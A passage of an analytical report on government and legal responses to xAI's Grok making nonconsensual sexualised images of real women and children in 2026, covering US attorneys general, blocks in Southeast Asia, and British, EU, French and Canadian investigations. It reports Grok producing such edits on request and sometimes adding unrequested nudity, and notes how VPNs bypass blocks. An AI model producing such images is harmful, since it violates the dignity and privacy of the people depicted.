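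That persistence is evidence of neglect or tolerance, but not of intent. In Kelley Drye's reading, the attorneys general did not accuse xAI of designing Grok for malicious purposes, but expected it to take responsibility once it knew about harmful use. The passages in CNHI are a little harsher, since the attorneys general wrote that Grok "seemed to be actually encouraging this behavior by design". They made a narrower claim about what xAI had done on purpose, saying that it had developed text models for explicit exchanges and given its image models a spicy mode.

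The evidence supports the narrower claim about explicit content well. Extending that claim to nonconsensual content is an inference, because a company can offer explicit pictures of fictional adults and still refuse to undress real people in images. xAI failed to separate the two.

### A generator inside a social network

The connection to X is the best supported of the five reasons, although the attorneys general overstated it. The D.C. Attorney General said that by building its models into X, xAI gave millions of people an easy way to alter photographs that others had posted.

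Ding and colleagues sort the technologies behind NCII into eleven categories with five roles: making the images, distributing them, helping people find the tools, supplying infrastructure and handling payment. A typical nudify app only makes the images, but Grok, their case study, also distributed them. They based the case study on five news headlines from 7 to 9 January, so it illustrates their classification but doesn't test it. Other reporting confirms that Grok both made and distributed the images.

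*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a contrasting case on 4chan. It used software to collect 41 days of posts, from 27 January to 8 March 2026, on a board where people request sexual pictures, and identified 24,105 explicit AI-made images and videos of real people. About 56 percent showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier research. That share is approximate, because the software that sorted celebrities from others was right 88 percent of the time in a check. Pictures of private people rarely left the thread where they first appeared, and the people shown might never find out about them.

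Secret circulation is harmful too, but @Grok's replies also made the abuse public.

@Grok's volume was also far higher. The 4chan items come to about 590 a day, while Conger and colleagues estimated that @Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day at New Year. The comparison is rough, because everything in the 4chan count was explicit and much of what @Grok posted was not.

No other major AI lab seems to have run an account that would edit a stranger's photograph on request and publish the result beneath the original. This is a difference in how the product worked, whatever xAI intended. It supports half of the attorneys general's first reason, that Grok "facilitated" public spreading, though the evidence that it "promoted" nonconsensual images is thin. "Unique among the major AI labs" is still too strong, since Meta is also a major AI developer and has put its assistant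 into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

The argument applies to the @Grok account, which had largely stopped making these pictures by 23 January, but less to Grok's separate website, which worked much more like an ordinary nudify tool.

### Whether xAI would set the standard

The claim about industry benchmarks is the weakest. The attorneys general based it on xAI's "size and market share", but ChatGPT and Gemini both had far more users than Grok. The Reuters test suggests that the main rivals already refused requests that Grok granted, so better safeguards at xAI would have brought Grok up to an existing standard.

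The official response to Grok could more plausibly set a precedent than xAI's example, because the pressure for a common standard comes from governments. On 16 February the British government said it would make providers of AI chatbots responsible for preventing illegal content, according to DW's *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar* (2026). The existing rules applied only to content that users shared with one another. In May, Minnesota, one of the states behind the letter, passed a law forbidding the owners of websites and apps from letting users nudify pictures. Kelley Drye expected attorneys general to seek the same protections from other AI companies.

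### The trade beyond Grok

Critics can fairly object that a letter to one company doesn't address a much larger trade. In the table below, WIRED estimated the figure for Telegram bots, and the 4chan figure comes from Cui and colleagues. Ding and colleagues collected the others from earlier investigations.

| Part of the trade | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| Apps in Google's and Apple's stores that could undress people in photographs | Over 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue |
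| 34 providers of nudify tools | Over 24 million visitors in September 2023 |
| About 50 bots on Telegram | About 4 million users a month |
| Adapted versions of freely downloadable models, most of them sexual | Almost 35,000 |
| One 4chan board | 24,105 images and videos in 41 days |

These figures measure different things, and not every download or visit leads to an abusive picture, but they show that the trade did not depend on Grok.

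The two forum studies differ on how much people on the forums used Grok. Medeiros and colleagues found that Grok accounted for 12.9 percent of all mentions of AI models on 4chan, slightly more than one of the best-known downloadable models. Those mentions predate the "Edit Image" button and the New Year surge, so Grok already had a reputation in these circles. But the researchers did not look at any images, so the figure does not measure how often people used Grok to make them.

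Cui and colleagues examined the images and found that downloadable models dominated. One family of models produced about 42 percent of the fully synthetic pictures, and a single model produced two thirds of the videos. They saw few cases of people defeating the safeguards of general-purpose tools. However, they could not reliably tell which model had been used to alter a real photograph, and Grok was notorious for such alterations. They also began collecting data after X had restricted @Grok. Grok's share could therefore be higher than their results suggest, though probably not high enough to change the overall finding.

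Most of the attorneys general had written to other companies before they wrote to xAI. Of the 35 offices that signed the January letter, 33 had also signed the August 2025 letters to search engines and payment companies, according to the list published by the National Association of Attorneys General. The exceptions were the District of Columbia and the Northern Mariana Islands.

xAI was also in a position to do what they asked. It ran Grok itself and could make it refuse a request at any time. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download has no such control, because it cannot recall the copies. Cui and colleagues found that 63 percent of the explicit models shared through one archive had disappeared from their original host at least once, yet people could still download them.

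Action against one supplier can push users to another. Ding and colleagues report that after a large model-sharing site banned models of real people in 2025, users moved more than 5,000 of them to a different site. Medeiros and colleagues found that talk of such tools rose on 4chan about two months after the ban, which may also be a sign that users moved elsewhere, but they still took the ban as evidence that a hosting company can act effectively. Some people whom Grok refused probably went elsewhere too, but few of the alternatives would have posted the picture where the victim's followers could see it.

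Some in Washington also focused on Grok. On 9 January, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, according to Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app* (2026). Investigators later counted 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photographs, and both companies removed dozens after press coverage. NBC News reported in April that Apple had also threatened to remove Grok.

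### The user's responsibility and the developer's

Musk's main defence was that users were to blame. "Obviously, Grok does not spontaneously generate images," he wrote on 14 January, adding that it generated them "only according to user requests" (Deccan Herald, 2026). This is true apart from a few cases in which Grok added nudity that nobody had requested, and it matters morally because somebody chose each of the women. The attorneys general acknowledged these users' responsibility when they asked xAI to suspend them.

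Like Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama make pictures only on request, but they refused the requests that Grok granted in the Reuters test. The users' behaviour was the same, so it cannot explain the different results. A user's guilt also does not reduce the developer's responsibility, because both can be fully at fault for the same picture.

American law is closer to Musk's view. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes, from 44 states, and found that only five explicitly dealt with technology companies. The great majority targeted the individuals who make, request or share the images. The count may be slightly low, since Michigan's law imposes a heavier sentence on people who run an app for the purpose. Of the five, only the laws in Arkansas, Tennessee and Texas covered the tools that create the images, and none of those three states signed the letter.

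The wording of such laws could decide a case about Grok. Tennessee's law covers tools designed to create the prohibited material, which a general-purpose image editor might not be. Arkansas's attorney general can sue the developer of a tool that people have used for deepfakes if the tool lacked reasonable safeguards. xAI would find it much harder to defend Grok under the Arkansas law.

Starting with the developer also has practical advantages. More than 95 percent of the 4chan posts that Medeiros and colleagues studied had no lasting identity attached, so the police would struggle to find the people behind them. X's users do have accounts, and the company could connect those accounts to the requests more easily than any outsider could. One change to Grok could also stop thousands of users at once, whereas prosecutors have to pursue them one by one.

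### The charge of censorship

Musk's other defence was to accuse the British government of censorship, as he had done two weeks before the letter. He also asked why it was "so fascist", according to City AM's *Musk hits out at ‘fascist’ UK*. Radio Royal reports that he shared a post that read "So what if Grok can put people in bikinis?" and mentioned "millions" of other apps. Experts quoted by Fortune (2026) had warned that enforcement in Britain might turn into a geopolitical fight over free speech.

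He was right that other AI tools could make bikini pictures. But City AM noted that his examples were non-sexualised images of women, while the complaints about Grok concerned images of child abuse and altered photographs of real women and girls. The charge is even weaker as an answer to the attorneys general, because Republicans and Democrats led the group together and their published demands concern CSAM and sexualised pictures of real people, not anyone's opinions.

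The demands still raise a legitimate free-speech question in some cases. They covered bikini pictures, many of them lawful, and the published versions contain no exception for satire. The bikini pictures of Keir Starmer that Musk shared were crude, but they were also a comment on a politician. The Take It Down Act allows for such cases with its exception for matters of public concern, and US courts limit how far officials can press a company to suppress lawful speech. An exception for political satire would have resolved most of this objection while doing little for a user who wanted to digitally undress a private person.

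## Countries that blocked Grok or demanded quick action, January 2026

Three Southeast Asian countries blocked Grok in January 2026 over its sexual images. All three left X itself available and told the company that it had to deal with the problem before Grok could return. Malaysia, one of the three, restored access on 23 January, the day the 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI. India and Japan made demands but did not block Grok.

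| Country | Grok blocked | Access restored | Length | Laws cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February | 22 days | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | 12 days | Communications and Multimedia Act, Online Safety Act |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | 5 days | Cybercrime Prevention Act, Anti-Child Pornography Act |

A government enforces such a block by ordering internet providers to stop connecting customers to Grok's website and app. Providers often do this by disabling the lookup that turns a site's name into a numeric address. Users can get around this fairly easily with another lookup service or a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a different country. The @Grok account is even harder to block because its replies are ordinary posts on X, and a provider can hardly block them without blocking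 X itself.

Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, a commentary from a Singapore research institute, attributes the blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines to past experience. All three governments had blocked pornography, gambling or illegal sales before, so they already had the laws and the technical means. Indonesia and Malaysia have Muslim majorities and the Philippines is mostly Catholic, but Trajano rejects religious conservatism as the explanation because other conservative countries did not act.

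### Indonesia

Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital acted first, a day after X limited @Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. The minister, Meutya Hafid, called nonconsensual sexual deepfakes "a serious violation of human rights, dignity and the safety of citizens", DW reported. Alexander Sabar, a senior official, said initial findings showed that Grok had no effective safeguards against making pornographic pictures from real photographs of Indonesians, according to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). The ministry also summoned X to explain itself and present concrete measures against further misuse.

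The ministry relied on a 2020 regulation for private companies that run online services. Antara, Indonesia's state news agency, says the regulation gives the government broad authority to restrict platforms that fail to moderate prohibited content.

That breadth had worried rights groups for years. In an open letter, Human Rights Watch (2021) and many other organisations asked the government to repeal the regulation, which they considered a threat to human rights. In July 2022 the ministry used it to block eight sites, including PayPal, Yahoo and the games store Steam, because their owners had not registered with the government, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Amicus Curiae Brief* (2023), a submission to a Jakarta court. The same power later let the ministry act quickly against Grok.

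Indonesia kept its block on Grok the longest. In late January, the ministry was still waiting to be certain that the company would comply, according to The Star's *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026). The ministry said it blocked more than 2.7 million items of "negative content" in 2025, about three quarters of them related to online gambling.

Access returned after X Corp. sent the minister a letter. RRI's *Indonesia's Government Closely Monitors Grok on Social Media* (2026) reports that the company said it had strengthened technical protections, restricted some features, refined its policies and their enforcement, and activated procedures for responding to incidents. Neither RRI nor VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* names any of the restricted features. (RRI dates the ministry's statement to 1 January, but the correct date is 1 February.)

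Sabar said the ministry would continuously verify and test the measures and suspend Grok again if it found violations. Neither outlet mentions a test before access returned, so Indonesia seems to have accepted the written commitment before testing the measures.

### Malaysia

The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, the country's internet regulator, sent notices to X Corp. and xAI on 3 and 8 January before it blocked Grok. X Corp.'s replies, on 7 and 9 January, relied mainly on users to report harmful content, according to SoyaCincau's *Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards* (2026). The regulator found this inadequate because the risk came from the tool's design.

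It was right about that, because by the time anyone can report one of @Grok's pictures, the account has already published it. People may also never report it. The regulator had recorded only 17 complaints about Grok by 22 January. Marketing-Interactive's *X pledges safeguards in response to Grok safety concerns, says Fahmi* lists six official complaints, two police reports, eight tags on social media, and one complaint filed by the regulator itself.

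On 11 January Malaysia's regulator told internet providers to restrict Grok's website and mobile app. Two days later the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, said the restriction applied only to Grok and its length would depend on how far X complied with Malaysian law, according to Bernama's *Obscene Content* (2026). The Guardian soon found that people in Malaysia could still use Grok.

Malaysia also threatened to sue. Its regulator appointed solicitors but did not specify what action they would bring, according to the Daily Tribune's *Malaysia lifts Grok ban* (2026). The regulator had less power over X than over larger networks because Malaysia requires licences only for platforms with at least eight million users in the country, and X has fewer. Fahmi said his ministry was considering changing that threshold.

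The minister said at first, on 15 January, that X would have to resolve the problem fully before the block was lifted, according to Bernama's *Temporary Block On Grok To Be Lifted Only After Safety Fix* (2026). On 21 January, X's Asia-Pacific representatives told him in an hour-long meeting that users could no longer make Grok generate or edit pornographic material, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Grok can no longer generate explicit content, says Fahmi* (2026).

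That assurance was sweeping, but Grok was still making sexualised edits for Reuters' testers in late January. The testers, however, did not ask for full nudity and were not in Malaysia.

Fahmi told Parliament on 22 January that the regulator would verify X's measures. The regulator lifted the block the next day after considering X's explanations and "initial confirmation", according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). It said it would keep monitoring Grok but did not disclose what the measures were. Engadget's headline, *Malaysia lifts ban on Grok after taking X at its word*, seems fair unless the regulator ran tests in those two days that it did not mention.

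### The Philippines

The Philippine government announced on 15 January that it would block Grok, even though X had said hours earlier that @Grok would stop putting real people in revealing clothes. "We need to clean the internet now," said Henry Aguda, the secretary of information and communications technology, in an AFP report carried by Newswav (*PH plans to ban Grok 'by tonight' over deepfakes*).

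The next day his department asked the telecommunications regulator to have Grok blocked nationwide within 24 hours. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026) says the department invoked the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012. Newswav's *Grok ban stays, barring safeguard measures* says it also invoked the law against child pornography.

Providers in the Philippines blocked Grok's website, but people could still use Grok inside X, according to BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk's Grok AI*. The scandal had come from Grok's use inside X, but by then the website seems to have had weaker safeguards, so it was the more useful one to block.

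xAI responded quickly. Aguda told GMA News that the company had already asked for a meeting and that he was open to lifting the block immediately. By 19 January his department considered the immediate misuse resolved, though it gave no details of the fixes, according to Technobaboy's *DICT acknowledges xAI's fixes, Grok set for comeback in Philippines* (2026). GizGuide's *DICT lifts ban* (2026) mentions stricter limits on prompts about real people.

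Reports differ on what xAI promised the Philippines. *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Interaksyon, quotes the government's cybercrime centre as saying the company had told it that Grok "will no longer use any content manipulation". AFP reported a promise to modify Grok for the local market, including the "total exclusion of pornographic content".

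Taken literally, the first promise would end all photo editing, even removing a stranger from a holiday picture, but might still allow pornography that Grok generates from scratch. The second would rule out such pornography but could still allow ordinary bikini edits.

It is unclear whether the Philippine government checked Grok's safeguards before lifting its block. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) says the government lifted the block after a technical assessment by several agencies. The Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in PHL after safety fixes* (2026) says the same assessment came before the block and was the reason for it. The Tribune's order fits the other reports better. The Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026) says the cybercrime centre announced the lifting on the basis of a pledge, before officials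 had met xAI to settle the terms of Grok's return.

DPEX Network's opinion article *PH's AI ban* (2026) accuses the Philippine government of both "bureaucratic overreach" and "corporate capitulation". Both charges have some merit, because the block also stopped people from using Grok's website for harmless purposes, and the government then gave up its leverage within a week, before it had settled the terms.

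### Governments that made demands without blocking Grok

India's government sent X and xAI a notice under the Information Technology Act, demanding that they remove existing obscene content and adopt stricter safeguards against new content.

Japan had much less to threaten the company with. On 9 January the Cabinet Office summoned representatives of X's Japanese subsidiary, gave them written questions and asked for improvements. It suggested that it might otherwise issue "administrative guidance", which is non-binding official advice, under the AI Promotion Act. That law relies on voluntary cooperation and has no penalties for misusing AI. When the minister Kimi Onoda disclosed the meeting on 16 January, X had not answered.

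Singapore also chose to talk to X, which has duties there under an online safety code. On 20 January, Singapore's media regulator said X had taken measures, including stopping Grok from producing nonconsensual intimate images, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore in talks with X*.

### What the blocks achieved

The blocks probably got the companies to engage faster. Malaysia received what Fahmi called pro forma replies before its block, and X's representatives came to his ministry ten days after it. xAI was in touch with the Philippine government within three days of the block there, while Japan still had no answer after a week. These few cases are consistent, but they involve different officials and different parts of Musk's business.

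It is much harder to show that the blocks changed Grok. X had already limited @Grok to subscribers before Indonesia acted. Its worldwide ban on using @Grok to make revealing edits came four days after the Indonesian block. But Britain's online safety regulator had opened an investigation two days before the ban, and California announced one the same day. Any of these could have influenced X, and the company never said which did.

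Some of what X offered the countries that blocked Grok may have been changes it had already made everywhere. Ireland's Department of Enterprise reported that X told an Irish minister it had stopped Grok on X, worldwide, from removing or reducing people's clothing. Neither Ireland nor Singapore had blocked Grok. If Malaysia received only the same assurance, it gained nothing from its block that other countries did not also get.

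The Philippine pledge is the most likely to have been a real concession. It came after X's worldwide announcement, and AFP described it as a change for the local market. It also seems to have covered Grok's own app, which X's announcement had left out. But X had already promised to geoblock some images of real people in places where they were illegal, so xAI may only have been extending an existing plan. Without tests from inside the Philippines before and after 21 January, nobody can tell whether the app changed.

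Even if xAI kept the pledge, a local restriction, like X's geoblock, did not stop users abroad. Trajano also warns that blocking Grok could push harmful material to less regulated services or leave people exposed wherever safeguards are weakest. He proposes a common standard for the region, including risk assessments and safety requirements for image tools before they reach the market.

The blocks made Grok less convenient to misuse while they lasted, since some people would not have bothered with a VPN. But they did little for anyone whose picture @Grok had already posted, because X stayed online in all three countries and none of the promises reported there included taking those pictures down.

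## Investigations in Europe and Canada, compared with the letter

Authorities in Europe and Canada investigating Grok's images could demand internal records, and most could seek heavy penalties. The joint letter carried neither power. Yet by early December 2026, only Canada's Privacy Commissioner was known to have concluded that X and xAI broke the law.

One difficulty was that two companies ran the product. X Internet Unlimited Company, based in Dublin, operates X in Europe, while xAI ran the @Grok account and Grok's separate website and app. Laws written for social networks apply much more readily to X than to a chatbot that one person uses alone.

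### Britain's online safety case

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, asked X for an explanation on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires social networks to assess the risk that users will come across illegal content, take proportionate measures to prevent this, and remove illegal content swiftly once they know about it. Intimate image abuse and CSAM are "priority" categories, which carry stricter duties. Ofcom described its role as assessing whether a service took "appropriate steps" to keep people safe, so it is examining X's systems. A single illegal picture would not prove a breach.

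Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator's page on the case, gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it.

The case does not cover images made on Grok's own website. Ofcom (2026) said on 3 February that the Act mainly regulates search services and services where users share content with one another. If a chatbot makes a picture for one user without searching the internet, the Act generally applies only if the picture is pornographic or the user can share it with other users of the chatbot. The Act could therefore cover an edit that @Grok posted in a thread but not the same edit returned to one person by the website. This left Ofcom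 unable to investigate the route where the safeguards seemed weakest, since journalists had found in mid-January that the website would still undress people in photographs.

The Act requires age checks for pornographic pictures generated by a chatbot. Ofcom said it was considering whether to investigate xAI over this requirement, although age checks do not protect the person shown in the pictures.

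Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information the week after it opened the case. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom also announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok for February and March, in which its researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. X had restricted @Grok by then, so the audit could test those restrictions but could not recreate the conditions at New Year. Ofcom depends largely on X's records for that period.

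On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and set aside the questions about protecting children from pornography, without making a finding on them. Its staff had discovered that accounts with no verified age could sometimes see pornography that X meant to hide from them, and X fixed this when Ofcom raised it. This is the only improvement Ofcom has described, and Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that prompted the case.

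Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding by then, and X has the right to respond to one before any final decision. Ofcom hoped to publish another update by the end of the year, but a final decision in 2026 is very unlikely.

A block on X is even less likely. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, *Online Safety Act*, Ofcom's head of online safety explained that the regulator can start the court process only while a site is still breaking its duties (Griffiths, 2026). X announced its ban on revealing edits through @Grok two days after the investigation opened, so even if Ofcom decides that X broke the law in early January, it would have to show that the breach continued. Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order urgent temporary measures itself, because a court-led process cannot be especially quick. Indonesia and Malaysia, by contrast, had blocked Grok within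 days on a ministry's or regulator's order.

### Britain's data protection case

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, contacted both companies in early January and opened formal investigations into them on 3 February. The ICO (2026) is examining whether they used people's personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built suitable safeguards into Grok. It can order a company to change its practices and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

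*X marks the spot*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, called data protection "arguably the more straightforward regulatory path". That seems right, because a photograph of a recognisable person is personal data wherever a company processes it. The ICO can examine Grok's website as well as X, and it does not have to decide whether a bikini picture is intimate enough to meet a criminal definition. It still has to establish which company was responsible for each use of a photograph and what legal basis that company had.

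The ICO had also been supervising eleven AI developers since 2025, and in October 2026 it announced that ten had made or promised changes, such as giving clearer information about how they use personal data. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reported that the ICO had paused its supervision of the eleventh, xAI, because of its formal investigation into Grok, which was still under way. A fine or an order could eventually achieve more than voluntary promises, but after eight months the investigation had produced neither.

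### New British offences, and an MP's lawsuit

Britain moved faster on criminal law, mainly because Parliament had already passed the relevant offence. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created an offence of making a "purported intimate image", a realistic fake that appears to show an adult in an intimate state, without that person's consent. But the government had not brought the provision into force, and critics accused it of delaying, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026). Ministers made the necessary regulations on 15 January, and the offence took effect on 6 February (Taylor Wessing, 2026). Sharing an intimate image without consent, including an AI-made one, was already illegal.

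Mills & Reeve, a law firm, raised the question of whether someone who types a request to Grok has "created" the resulting picture. Parliament largely avoided the problem by making the request a separate crime. The prosecutor must prove that the defendant intentionally asked for such an image of another person, that this person did not consent to the request, and that the defendant did not reasonably believe they had consented. None of these elements requires a finished picture, so a user could apparently commit the offence even if Grok refused.

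This goes much further than the US Take It Down Act, which does not criminalize making a forgery and keeping it. It may still be difficult to enforce. The Law Society Gazette pointed out that police need the platform's records to establish who requested a picture, and that detection may be impossible if the user made it privately and never shared it. A public request to @Grok is easier to investigate because the request and the reply normally appear in the same thread, but police would still have to link the account to a person.

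Ministers also wanted to make platforms act before anyone complained. On 12 January, the day Ofcom opened its case, the technology secretary announced that the creation and request offences would become priority offences under the Online Safety Act. In February, Hanson and Levitt (2026) repeated that plan in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* and introduced a ban on nudify tools, which the government had already promised in its strategy on violence against women and girls. The Grok images may have hastened the ban, but ministers had other reasons for it.

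The ban became law on 29 April as part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Section 99, *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a thing "for use as" a generator of fake intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant had done so. According to Osborne Clarke (2026), the offence applies to companies as well as individuals.

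A dedicated undressing app would plainly meet the test. Grok is a harder case because most of its functions have nothing to do with nudity, which is why the Law Society Gazette thought an outright ban on it unlikely. A prosecutor could cite spicy mode as evidence that xAI supplied a generator of sexual images, but the company could reply that it built the setting for fictional adults. The attorneys general's "feature, not a bug" argument had the same weakness, since evidence that xAI meant Grok to make explicit images doesn't show that it meant Grok to make nonconsensual ones.

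Tang (2026) wrote in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* that the Act would take effect on 29 June. The Home Office published guidance for police on the new offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October.

The Act also requires platforms to remove a nonconsensual intimate image within 48 hours of a report, the same period as under the Take It Down Act, and to prevent people from uploading it again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Executives can face personal liability. MLex added that AI chatbots were "set to be" brought under the rules on illegal content, which would close the gap that kept Ofcom from investigating Grok's website. These changes are probably Britain's most useful response so far, although they will mainly help future victims.

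Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, brought a civil claim instead. On 3 June she sued Musk's AI company for misuse of private information, saying that people had used Grok to make fake sexualised images of her. To win, she must show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy, which the court would then weigh against freedom of expression. The company could argue that a fabricated body reveals nothing private about her. Asato could reply that a convincing fake intrudes on her in much the same way as a real photograph. If she wins, other people in Britain could rely on the judgment to seek damages without waiting for a regulator.

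### The European Commission's case against X

The European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. The DSA requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the serious risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content. They must do this every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, impose temporary measures or make a company's promises binding.

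The evidence against X on risk assessment looks strong. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. X described CSAM as a "highly adversarial area" in one report, yet rated its spread as a "low risk item". On protecting minors, it focused on their ages and their access to the platform, which overlooks a child who has never used X but appears in a photograph someone else posts there.

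Vergnolle argues that X could not avoid assessing Grok just because another company made it, since each version of Grok is either part of X's service or a related system that X had to consider. This argument is very persuasive for @Grok and the chat inside X, but less certain for Grok's separate website, which people can use without X. Even so, X created at least some of the risk by adding an "Edit Image" button that sent users from other people's photographs to that website.

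A second issue is whether X and xAI did enough to reduce the risk. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team supposedly had two or three people for most of 2025. By an outside estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of that year. A team that small can write effective filters but would struggle to test each new image feature before release or respond to a sudden wave of abuse.

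The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle published her article. Its first penalty under the DSA suggests it may need much longer. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that the Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 after a two-year investigation. That case concerned matters such as deceptive blue checkmarks, not Grok's images.

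### Ireland's inquiry and the new EU ban

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which takes the lead on X for the EU because the company's European business is in Dublin, opened its own inquiry in February. It is examining the apparent creation and publication on X of nonconsensual intimate "and/or sexualised" images of people in Europe, including children (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The wording is broad enough to include bikini pictures. The inquiry covers data protection principles, the company's legal basis for using the photographs, safeguards in the product's design and whether X assessed the risks beforehand.

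Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the Irish regulator can order changes and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The regulator named only X's Dublin company and described the inquiry as covering Grok "within the X platform", so the inquiry seems narrower than the British one. It does not appear to have announced a decision by December 2026.

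Irish police were meanwhile looking for individual offenders. They had about 200 investigations into Grok images in mid-January and 244 by 3 March, around half of them related to CSAM. These investigations are not confirmed crimes, but they show that some victims went to the police as well as to regulators.

EU lawmakers also changed the AI Act, which sets rules for AI systems sold or used in the EU. The Commission had proposed simplifying the Act in November 2025, before the New Year surge. In March 2026 members of the European Parliament backed adding a ban on systems that make sexually explicit or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) announced a political agreement on 7 May. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) dates publication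 of the final regulation to 24 July. The ban took effect on 2 December. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* describes it as three new provisions in the Act's list of prohibited practices.

The timing suggests that Grok helped prompt the ban, though nudify apps had given lawmakers cause for one well before 2026. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that it applies to

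- systems that a company puts on the EU market for the purpose of making such images or CSAM;
- systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent this; and
- deployers, the Act's term for organisations and professionals that use an AI system.

The EU rule on missing safety measures is the one that fits Grok, because a regulator would have to prove only that xAI failed to take reasonable steps to stop people from making nonconsensual images, not that it wanted them to. The British offence of supplying a generator has no equivalent provision, so the EU rule should be easier to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. The ban probably does not cover ordinary users, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer generally excludes personal, non-professional use.

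The effect of the agreed wording will depend largely on what counts as reasonable. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, members originally wanted to exempt systems whose safety measures were "effective". The agreed wording may be more forgiving, because a company can make a reasonable effort and still fail to prevent many of these images. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of the two members who led the negotiations, nevertheless called the result an "outright ban", a description that suits dedicated nudify apps better than Grok.

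Fines for violating the ban can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Regulators can apply the ban to the version of Grok that xAI's successor now offers in the EU, but not to what Grok did in January.

Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the DSA. She is right that the DSA already covered much of what went wrong on X. But the DSA imposes its heaviest duties on large platforms, while the AI Act also applies to the developer of a separate app. The new ban therefore fills a gap, if regulators enforce it.

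### The criminal investigation in France

French ministers reported Grok's output to prosecutors on 2 January, two days into the surge, and called it "manifestly illegal". They also asked regulators to check whether X was complying with the DSA. French law already made it a crime to publish a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent, punishable by up to three years in prison if it is published online.

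Paris prosecutors were already investigating X over alleged manipulation of its algorithms and fraudulent extraction of data, and they extended that investigation to sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial. On 3 February, the prosecutors' cybercrime unit searched X's Paris offices with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. Prosecutors had summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to a hearing on 20 April, with other X staff as witnesses.

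A search can give investigators messages and records that the company might not have handed over willingly. The search does not establish guilt. It is also hard to tell how much of it concerned Grok, because the investigation covers several subjects.

Musk did not attend the hearing. The prosecutors said the investigation would continue without the people they had summoned, but they did not get his answers about what he knew and when, which matters because they seem to be interested in his motives. In March Le Monde reported that prosecutors suspected Musk had encouraged the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value. Musk's bikini post and X's record engagement in the following days are consistent with that suspicion, but neither shows that he wanted strangers to undress women and children in pictures, or that he was thinking about the company's value. The investigation had not led to a trial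 by December 2026.

France is the only country discussed here where the authorities tried to question Musk personally. The attorneys general wrote to his company, and the European regulators were examining corporate duties. A criminal case puts more pressure on individual executives, but prosecutors must meet a much higher standard of proof than regulators do.

### Canada's finding

In June 2026 the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that Grok's image tools had violated the country's private-sector privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act. The Act normally requires a company to have a person's consent to collect, use or disclose their personal information. Even with consent, the company may do so only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

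X and xAI had a weak case on consent because they had told the commissioner's office that they had no process for obtaining it from people in deepfakes. A woman who posts a holiday photograph on X expects other people to look at it, but she has not agreed to let a company make a sexualised version for a stranger.

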